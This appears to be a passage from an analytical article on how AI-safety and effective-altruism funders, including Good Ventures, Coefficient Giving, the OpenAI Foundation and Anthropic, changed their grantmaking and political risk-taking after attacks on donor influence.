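Good Ventures became more cautious before most of these events. In 2024 it withdrew from several causes, including the welfare of farmed shrimp. In a May 2025 podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka claimed that Moskovitz's concern for his reputation had narrowed what Open Philanthropy could support. He said a project had to be obviously safe because staff had little chance to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided. Moskovitz had explained the change differently, saying he had limited energy to defend projects he didn't believe in, but he accepted that others might have become more timid as a result.

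Two years after the withdrawal from shrimp, the memo still accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families." Singer (2026) replied in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* that the movement's donors had given $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. Dropping a cause that opponents can mock gives little protection when they are attacking a whole movement, and the cause loses its funding.

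Since then the largest funder has moved towards taking more political risk and working with more varied partners. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. In March 2026 Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving had no single theory of how to make AI go well and was backing several approaches. Its team that works with other donors had grown from two people to ten. Berger also warned that treating grantees like subcontractors would make the accusation of donor control true.

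In July Coefficient Giving hired its first managing director of public policy, Caleb Watney, who had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and worked at the free-market R Street Institute. In *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he praised a "rare balance of ambition and pluralism". His background should help with Republicans, but he oversees both grants for US AI policy and the organisation's relations with government, and critics of donor influence will notice that combination.

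Coefficient Giving asks applicants for AI governance grants to identify the most serious ways their project could do harm, but it doesn't require projects to be risk-free. In September 2026, Berger told Smith that "being weird is a cost" but a natural part of philanthropy.

Newer donors are less experienced and could move much faster. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, and Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, according to TNW. Anthropic's programme doesn't place fellows in government offices, but it puts people funded by an AI company inside organisations that may need to criticise that company.

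Leicht wants the new donors to commit money early to many separate groups with different politics, so that no single network can be the target. That would help if the groups had different backers. If the same few donors funded all of them, opponents could publish a longer list of apparent fronts, and one scandal could still damage every group.

Not everyone has pulled back in response to the attacks. Three weeks after the White House campaign began, the Tarbell Center announced that it would spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027, even though conservative outlets had criticised its journalism fellowships (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*).
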